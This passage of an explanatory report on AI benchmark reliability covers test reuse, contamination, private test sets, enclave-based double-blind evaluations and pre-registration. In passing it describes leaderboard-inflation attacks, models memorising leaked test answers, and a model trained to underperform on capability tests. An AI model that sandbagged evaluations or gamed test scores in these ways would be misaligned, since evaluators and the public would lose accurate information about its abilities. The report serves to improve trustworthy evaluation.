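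P(at least one score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k · e^(−2ε²n)

Here *n* is the number of questions and ε is the size of the error, so 0.05 means five percentage points. Setting *k* to 1 gives the bound for a single model. To find the margin that holds with at least 95% probability, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

With 500 questions, the margin of error for a single model is 6.1 points. If a company tests 100 models and announces the best score, the margin grows to 9.1 points, because that score is probably due in part to luck. For the best of 10,000 models, it is 11.4 points. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so a company can use one test on a great many models before the margin becomes too wide to be useful. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the margin. These margins apply only to questions from the same pool,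 so a high score on 500 repairs to Python code doesn't guarantee a high score in other programming languages.

### When each score guides the next model

The formula requires that nobody chose a model after seeing how earlier ones had scored on the same questions, but developers often choose models this way. A team tries a change, sees the score rise from 61 to 62 and keeps the change, although the extra point may come from a quirk of those questions. After hundreds of such decisions, the model may suit the test set better than it suits the pool, even if nobody on the team has seen any of the questions.

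Blum and Hardt show how far a deliberate attack can inflate a test score. If a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 500 lists of random answers, about half of the lists will score slightly above 50%. The attacker keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each list kept is right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score is roughly 71%, although the same method would get 50% on new questions. This 21-point error is about twice the margin that the formula allows for 501 models fixed in advance.

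*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which limits how much each score reveals about the hidden data. Developers can reach that data only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, the program returns the hidden-data result with random noise added. A developer who seldom overfits therefore learns very little about the hidden questions and can keep submitting queries. The permitted number of queries grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

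The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, is designed for leaderboards. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one point, the leaderboard can change only about 100 times however many models people submit, which gives developers little information to exploit. The worst-case error for k submissions on n questions is of the order of (log k / n)^⅓. Ignoring constants, this is about 23 points for 500 submissions on 500 questions, which is too large to be useful, and about 5 points for the same number of submissions on 50,000 questions. In Blum and Hardt's own trial, the Ladder did better than its guarantee, and the attack produced only a small bias.

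AI benchmark operators usually publish every score, often with a breakdown by task, and the breakdown makes rankings less reliable. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks using random combinations of two existing models. In one version, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw a combination's task-by-task results unless an earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every task. On average, the attack produced a "false winner", which ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones, in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task-by-task results. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners.

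### Why benchmarks worked anyway

The test sets that researchers shared and reused for decades did not become worthless, although by this reasoning they should have. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both of the 2015 papers, has focused on explaining why. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Beating the record on a benchmark became the main way to justify a new method, a practice that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), using Hardt's phrase, calls the "iron rule" of machine learning.

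Studies have found less overfitting to test sets than theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one hidden set throughout and a second set, used once, decides the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. Allouah and Duchi recount that when other researchers collected new test images for older vision benchmarks, accuracy shifted but the models' relative progress largely held. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the textbook rule by tuning models' settings to their test scores on five small tasks. This inflated the scores, but often by less than other noise, and the order of the models hardly changed.

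Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers respond mostly to results that convincingly beat the record, and so behave as if the Ladder algorithm were in place. Allouah and Duchi's results limit how far this explanation applies, because a benchmark with many task scores has many records to beat.

When a test set is reused, the claim "our model beats its rivals" may hold up better than "our model solves 80% of such tasks". But the ranking still depends on all the developers having had similar opportunities to tune, and it is unreliable if one of them has seen the questions.

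### How much contamination inflates a score

Developers train language models on text from across the web, which includes many published benchmarks. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this contamination by deliberately adding test problems to the training text. They used the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and varied the number of copies of the test set from 0 to 3,162, with a separate model for each combination.

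With up to ten copies of the test in their training data, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to its ceiling. The researchers then altered the problems, changing only the wording or only the numbers. Scores fell to between 0 and 0.04%, no better than those of models that had never seen the test. The contaminated models had memorised solutions and gained no measurable skill at mathematics.

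Even after training on a single copy of the test set, most of the models predicted the text of the solutions better than any amount of clean training would have allowed, if the trend for clean models is a guide. Contamination also made scores more sensitive to randomness in the models' sampling. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1, lightly contaminated models lost about half of their score, while heavily contaminated ones fell by a factor of up to 40. An unusually steep drop might therefore be a sign of contamination in other models.

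These doses don't translate directly to commercial models. A hundred copies of the MATH test set are about 140 million tokens, roughly 2% of the training text of the largest model in the experiment and a fifth of the smallest one's. They would be a tiny fraction of the text for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and adding fresh text weakened the effect in the experiment. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The experiment also could not show how a capable model might use a partly remembered solution, because models this small solve almost no competition problems unaided.

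Deliberate cheating is simpler. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small, dated variants of BART and T5 that scored highly on the HELM leaderboard after training on public test questions, but again did not generalise meaningfully.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each task comes from a bug reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 from an older benchmark. Expert engineers reviewed 1,699 of the older benchmark's tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. The tasks and the human-written fixes were public throughout.

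OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. Over six months, the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

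OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation. One task, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had assorted problems. OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the highest score that a fair reading of the tasks allowed.

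OpenAI then looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced either the human-written fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

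The faulty tests increased the advantage that models gained from contamination. A task that requires an unstated function name is almost impossible for a model that has never seen the repair, but easy for one that has memorized it. An extra point at the top of the scale could therefore reflect exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming.

OpenAI gave good evidence that contamination happened but little evidence of its extent. It published striking examples but no count of affected tasks for each model. GPT-5 could also see the human-written fix while it questioned the models, though another model checked that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI competes with the makers of two of the three models, but it also implicated its own, and outsiders can look up the tasks. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page, *SWE-bench Verified*, and uses only 484 of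 the tasks. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with the public part of a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, where its search found rarer and milder contamination. It also called for more tests that experts write privately.

### Who can see the questions

"Private" can mean several things, as the tiers of ARC-AGI show. ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. A solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, divided the second version, ARC-AGI-2, into the following tiers.

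| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Practice and training |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' tests of their own systems |
| Semi-private | 120 | The foundation, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Scores for commercial models |
| Fully private | 120 | The foundation only | Final ranking of an offline contest |

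Trusting a score on the public evaluation set means trusting the developer's word that nobody trained on it. The semi-private set removes most of that worry because the foundation runs the test itself. But as in First Proof's tests, every question passes through the developer's computers, so the foundation has to rely on the company's promise not to keep the data. The foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a semi-private set in December 2024, and a later section covers the score and the cost.

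For the fully private set, entrants hand over their code, which runs on the contest's machines with no internet connection, so neither the questions nor the answers can leak. A company unwilling to hand over its model can't take part, so the best-protected set is seldom used to test the models behind the most striking announcements. Secure enclaves, the subject of the next section, are meant to avoid this trade-off.

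A test becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if it is fully private. The ARC Prize organisers estimated in 2024 that contests had given entrants as many as 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of the original ARC-AGI. Even if entrants had fixed all 10,000 systems before seeing any scores, the formula above would give a margin of 25 points. Entrants actually used the scores to improve their systems, which is one reason the organisers made new task sets for the second version.

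### FrontierMath: a private set with one privileged reader

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of several hundred original, unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The leading models at the time solved under 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25%. Most readers found this impressive in large part because the problems were private.

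OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, whose problems were withheld from the public. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the day of the o3 announcement because its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to use them for training. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed o3's 25% score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

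Epoch AI ran that test in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and the model scored about 10%, 15 points below OpenAI's result. OpenAI's result was probably based on the 180 problems in an early version of the benchmark, and Epoch AI's on 290 problems in a later one. With sets of those sizes, the gap is about four times the standard error, which is too large to be explained by chance.

Several other explanations remain, and more than one may be true:

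- **More computation.** Mark Chen of OpenAI had said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's chart also showed a lower figure for o3, close to what Epoch AI later found.
- **A better harness.** Epoch AI thought that OpenAI might have used a more powerful one internally.
- **Different problems.** The later version may simply have been harder.
- **A different model.** OpenAI staff said they had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December model, confirmed that the public one was different.
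- **Exposure to the problems.** OpenAI could have trained on them, or used them to choose between versions of the model.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the April score is slight evidence against it. Memorised answers would probably have raised the released model's score too, since OpenAI held most of the problems in Epoch AI's test. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions of the model. A company that promises not to train on a test set can still run the test after every change, and the attack on yes-or-no questions shows that scores alone can be enough to inflate a result. More computation and a different model seem sufficient to explain the difference in scores, but readers in December could not tell whether OpenAI had also used the test problems to improve its result.

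Epoch AI responded by reserving about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model does much better on the problems with shared solutions than on the reserved ones, exposure to the solutions is the likely reason. For a model that truly solves a quarter of both groups, chance alone can produce gaps of up to about 13 percentage points, so the comparison would detect heavy memorisation but could miss mild tuning. OpenAI was still to receive the wording of the reserved problems, and could in principle have paid someone to solve them. The reserved set was also not ready in December 2024, and by the time Epoch AI could run an independent test, OpenAI was offering a different system from the one that had scored 25%.

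### Hidden errors and saturation

Private test sets also prevent readers from checking the questions for mistakes. Three engineers had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 tasks still had serious faults. If the tasks had been secret, outsiders could not have confirmed the `get_annotation` problem or found others like it.

In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) describe a private benchmark of 128 office tasks built at their company, Iterate.ai. They cite "unfalsifiability by the reader" as a known risk of private tests, so they publish the procedure, including the algorithms, scoring rules and record format, while keeping the tasks sealed. Readers can then judge whether the grading method is sound, but they can't detect a wrong answer in the key. It would be better to let outside experts inspect the sealed questions and to publish old ones once they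 have been replaced. A public set made in the same way as the private one, as ARC-AGI has, also gives readers a sample to examine.

Secrecy may also fail to keep a benchmark useful for longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models. Their index is e^(−R²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's estimated standard error. It approaches 1 as the top scores get closer. On MATH-500, where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone.

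The comparison covers 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%, so the data are compatible with secrecy helping a great deal or not at all. The index also rises when a test has few questions, because the standard error is larger, and private tests may be short because their questions are expensive to write.

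Private sets would still be useful even if a larger sample confirmed the finding, because their main purpose is to prevent contamination. A private test that every leading model passes can no longer support the claim that one of them is the best. It may still be good evidence that they can all do the task, and better evidence than the same score on questions that anyone could have trained on.

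## Double-blind tests in secure enclaves

Testing a commercial model on private questions through the developer's online service exposes every question to the developer, as with First Proof and ARC-AGI's semi-private set. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines, but it would need the model's weights, which developers guard as valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports no known case in which the developer of a leading proprietary model gave an outside evaluator readable weights to protect a benchmark.

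The usual compromise is a contract in which the developer promises not to store the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such promises have long kept outside test questions confidential. That may be true, but a developer can break the promise by accident, for instance if a stored question ends up in later training data, and an outsider would have trouble noticing. A secure enclave is meant to protect the questions with hardware, so that much less depends on the promise.

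### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read. Chip makers such as Intel and AMD burn secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers for signing messages, and the maker publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An engineer at the cloud company who removed and read the memory would find only scrambled data.

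Encrypted memory is no help if the program inside the enclave sends the questions to the developer. Users therefore need evidence of which program is running, which the chip provides through attestation. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next, from the firmware up to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of the hashes, and users compare them with the ones they expect before sending any data. Users also supply a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

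A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular file, but not what the file does. Evaluators can learn that if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and so the same hash. They can then read the source code and confirm that the enclave is running it. Evaluators who lack the time can rely on others, because one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

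Users still have to trust the chip maker, partly because the lowest layers of software on the chip are closed. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. Their claim assumes the hardware has no exploitable flaws, but earlier secure chips had some. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, mentions side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, among the known weaknesses.

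### Two parties with secrets

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud provider. A developer and an evaluator who share an enclave also need protection from each other. An enclave can provide this, as in the classic puzzle of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree to run a short open-source program in the enclave that takes both balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the attestation before sending in a balance.

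The millionaires can both read the whole program, but in an AI test, the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's grading code may each contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues get around this by using the fact that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are public in standard software libraries. A developer can black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, without knowing what it computes.

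A full test has seven steps, which PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined, helps the parties to carry out:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, the evaluator gathers the questions and the grading code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The host can switch it off but has no other special power.
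3. Both ask the enclave for its signed report and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real assets and code, with any secret code blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

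### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computing and data transfer took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people reaching agreement took the rest, about 96% of the total.

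The test that Google DeepMind and its partners announced on 27 August 2026 used real confidential material from both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

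AVERI's test ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts memory and one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 graphics chip. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or responses in either test, and the evaluators never saw the model's weights.

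Trask and colleagues cite a figure of under 5% for the extra computation, taken from Nvidia's work on the H100. They did not measure it in the pilot. They say legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, much as in 2024.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, which took no payment for the work, gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the test had taken place but not how well the model did.

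### Google's several roles

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. First, AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of Gemini's code or confirm that every hidden part used only permitted operations, because rewriting the code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Second, the enclave's operating system is open source and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders could not reproduce individual builds because Google's build process takes private signing keys as an input. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

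These gaps matter more in combination. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider has little reason to conspire against its customer. In this case, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model and took part in the attestation process, and AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from Google. The announcement calls the guarantees "cryptographic", which makes them sound less dependent on Google than they were. Still, the arrangement was much safer than sending prompts through an ordinary service. A forgotten log file could no longer expose them, and Google would probably have had to deliberately subvert its own security product to read them.

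Moving the test to a neutral cloud would remove part of the conflict. The 2024 trial used Microsoft's Azure, which belonged to neither party, and relied on Microsoft and Nvidia for attestation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further, with fully open-source security processors in sealed cases that wipe their secrets if anyone tampers with them. The design is meant to withstand even governments, but several technical problems must be solved before anyone could build it.

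The other obstacle is size. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, fill 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 chips like the one in the pilot. Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that enclaves on graphics chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The technology has since advanced, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a confidential AI service on Google Cloud, built with Intel and Nvidia hardware, that can run "at global scale". But serving many customers is a different task from splitting one huge model across machines while two organisations keep secrets from each other. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that in large clusters, the timing of messages between chips might reveal proprietary details of a model. The 2026 team's next milestone is an encrypted cluster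 of many machines.

### What an enclave could add to a capability claim

The pilot provides almost no direct evidence of what Gemini can do. MLCommons grades systems on AILuminate by the percentage of responses that violate a safety standard, so a model that refused every request would probably do very well. Flash-Lite was also an undemanding choice, since Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and had made it generally available more than a year earlier.

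However, the procedure would work just as well with other questions. If an evaluator loaded unpublished mathematics problems instead of safety prompts, the test could fill several gaps left by contests. Developers could load unreleased models, which First Proof had to exclude, into an enclave without giving up control of them. If both parties had approved all the software, and it allowed no remote login or outside messages, a mathematician could not give the model a hint during the test, which the Olympiad organisers could not rule out. In principle, Epoch AI could also have tested the version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024, rather than a different version four months later.

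Tasks that require the internet would be harder to test this way, because the enclave has to block most outgoing messages to protect the questions. A literature search like the one behind the Erdős announcement would need either a copy of the literature inside the enclave or a carefully controlled connection to the internet.

Attestation identifies the software, but it does not by itself show that customers will get the same weights. A company could load a stronger model than the one it sells. An evaluator could check for this by putting the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service, but only if the model has been released. Dealing with a model trained to do badly on tests is harder, and Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem. This matters mainly when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since a company announcing a new ability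 wants a high score.

An enclave also cannot help if the test questions have already leaked into the model's training data. Reserve prompts that no model has processed largely avoid this problem, but an older private set may have leaked. To check, the evaluator would need to search the training data, which is usually secret too. EleutherAI describes how an outsider used PySyft to query a developer's private training data. The outsider wrote the query on mock data, then submitted the code for the developer to review. An evaluator searching for secret test questions this way would have to keep them out of the code, since the developer reads it.

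An enclave also does not force anyone to publish the result. The parties decide in advance who receives it, so a company could agree to ten confidential tests and announce only the best one. For a capability announcement, the contract would need to require the evaluator to publish the score, whatever it is. The contract should probably also name a third party who can inspect disputed answers, because a developer that sees neither the questions nor the responses cannot show that the evaluator marked an answer incorrectly.

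In *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST has also launched a programme that tests volunteered models on unseen data in its own sealed-off environment, starting with image analysis. Using a neutral host like this is simpler than using an enclave if both sides trust the host. Mitchell's *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (2026) reports that an enclave service for testing medical AI on confidential patient records opened in August.

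### The word "double-blind"

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug and who received a placebo, which protects the result from their expectations. AVERI's staff knew that the model was Gemini, though a scientist who read Google DeepMind's headline might assume that the graders did not know whose model they were marking.

In the pilot, "double-blind" means that Google could not see the prompts and AVERI could not see the weights. Only hiding the prompts makes a score more trustworthy. Hiding the weights protects Google's property and makes the company willing to take part, but an evaluator who had the weights could measure the model just as accurately and could also examine its inner workings. Isaac and colleagues explain the term in the announcement, so a careful reader would not be misled. But people often repeat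 headlines without the definitions, and "mutual secrecy", which Trask and colleagues also use, would have been more exact.

The difference matters when grading takes judgement, such as when deciding whether a response about self-harm breaks a standard. First Proof hid the systems' names from its referees but could not hide the questions from the companies. An evaluator could do both by running several companies' models in enclaves and giving the graders the responses under random names.

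## Pre-registration and cryptographic commitments

A company that tests its model on secret questions in an enclave can still decide afterwards what to report. It might leave out a category in which the model did badly, or change the pass mark. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this by having the testers publish the test, the scoring rule and the planned analysis before anyone knows the result. Readers can later compare what the testers did with the plan.

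Keeping test questions private protects against contamination, but the company can still choose among its results. Pre-registering the test plan removes most of that freedom, though the model may have memorised the answers if the questions are public. Testers can combine the two methods by registering how they will choose and score the questions without publishing them.

### What an AI test has to fix in advance

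Medical trials register a drug, a dose and a main outcome. An AI test has more settings, and most of them can change the score. A useful plan states:

- the exact model version, since companies update models without renaming them
- the harness, including the full text of the prompts
- the budget of money, time or tokens for each question
- the number of runs, and whether the score is their average or their best
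- the scoring rule, including what happens to unreadable answers
- the stopping rule, which says when testing ends
- a promise to publish the result if the model fails

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how strict pre-registration can be. The researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before testing three leading models, with five trials per model in each part of the study. Their program checked the model identifier returned with every answer and aborted if it differed from the registered one. If they later found a flaw in a criterion, they had to issue a new version of the plan and flag the change.

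The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models and will announce any difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the tester checks the results once, the chance of announcing a false difference is 5%. If the tester checks five times, at equal intervals through the questions, and stops at the first significant difference, the chance rises to about 14%.

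The promise to publish matters because unsuccessful results often go unreported. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, but only 48% of negative ones. Public registration can't force anyone to publish, but it lets outsiders see when a result is missing.

### The record in medicine and psychology

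*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large randomised trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, whereas all of the later ones had, on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov.

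Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials had a significant positive result on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, not far below the old rate of 57%. This is the study's best evidence that registration itself made a difference, because it shows how the earlier successes could have arisen.

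Psychologists have made similar comparisons, many of them using registered reports, in which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect any data. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three such studies, and *Registered reports* adds an early example from parapsychology, the study of alleged powers such as extrasensory perception.

| Comparison | Positive results when registered | Positive results otherwise |
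|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials | 8% | 57% |
| Psychology (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology (Toth and colleagues) | 48% | 66% |
| Parapsychology, single tests | 8.4% | 28.4% |

Parapsychology is a useful case because most scientists think psychic powers don't exist. If they are right, a sound method should by chance give significant results about 5% of the time. The registered figure of 8.4% is compatible with that, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.0% to 16.8%, but the unregistered figure of 28.4% is far too high.

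Registered studies could also find fewer effects because they are worse at detecting real ones. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes evidence against this. In one study, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, using 19 criteria. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any.

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register or not. *PREreview of Preregistration Works* (Mody, Zahara and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to a study of animal research that compared 22 registered papers with 33 others. Teams that volunteer to register may already be more careful, their topics may differ, and reporting habits change over time. In psychology, journals also usually agree to publish registered reports whatever the result, so the comparison mixes the effect of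 a fixed plan with the effect of guaranteed publication.

The heart trials avoid the problem of volunteers but have a worse one, because the registered and unregistered trials come from different periods. Every trial in the later group had registered and none in the earlier group had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, for example, which made it harder for new treatments to add a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the drop. Their tables also show that 18 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of them must have registered after the work had begun. The effect is in the same direction across fields, and selective reporting would produce it, but these studies don't show how large the effect of registration alone is.

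### When the tester can try the model first

An AI tester can see how a released model responds before registering a test, whereas a medical researcher has to wait until patients take the drug. The tester can try twenty prompts in an afternoon, keep the one that gives the desired result and register it the next morning. The registration would be genuine, and anyone who repeated the test would probably get the same answer, but neither would show that the tester had discarded the other prompts.

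*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their whole procedure, together with rules for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they register, they can't tune the procedure to it.

Thomas and colleagues tried the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, models read food diaries and said which of two days had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.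 About 74% of the hacks in the first task and 73% in the second failed on the next model. They also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. Of seven combinations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the first eligible new model, Grok 4.20.

The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would pick the later day at least 53 times in about 31% of trials, and so would fall short of 53 in about 69% of repeats. Many of the hacks may have been luck rather than clever prompting. The protocol is useful even then, because testing on a new model exposes lucky results as well as tuned ones.

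Running the test on the next model suits researchers who use models as measuring instruments, but a company announcing a model has to test that model. The company could register its test plan before it finishes training the model, or ask an outsider who has never used the model to write the plan.

### Pre-registered studies of AI

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reported that pre-registration was still uncommon in the field and proposed a lightweight two-step version. Several later studies show how pre-registration can affect claims about AI.

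*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people attempted tasks that model the steps of making a virus, 77 with access to leading AI models and 76 with only the internet. The registered main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed all three.

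Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues report this as a secondary result. They also label as post hoc an estimate that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People could cite the main outcome to argue that the models are harmless, or the cell-culture result to raise the alarm, but readers can tell from the registration which of the two the trial set out to test.

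Researchers often change their plans after registering them, which weakens the registration less if readers can see the changes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) registered its plan in February 2025 and amended it three times. The latest amendment, in August 2026, added another version of the main analysis, and the paper reports that the different versions gave similar results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) logs its departures from its plan, including a new main statistical method. It had also registered a second phase with fresh questions but then reused old ones, and it calls those results purely descriptive. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists its dated protocols in a table, including one that found nothing and one that was never run.

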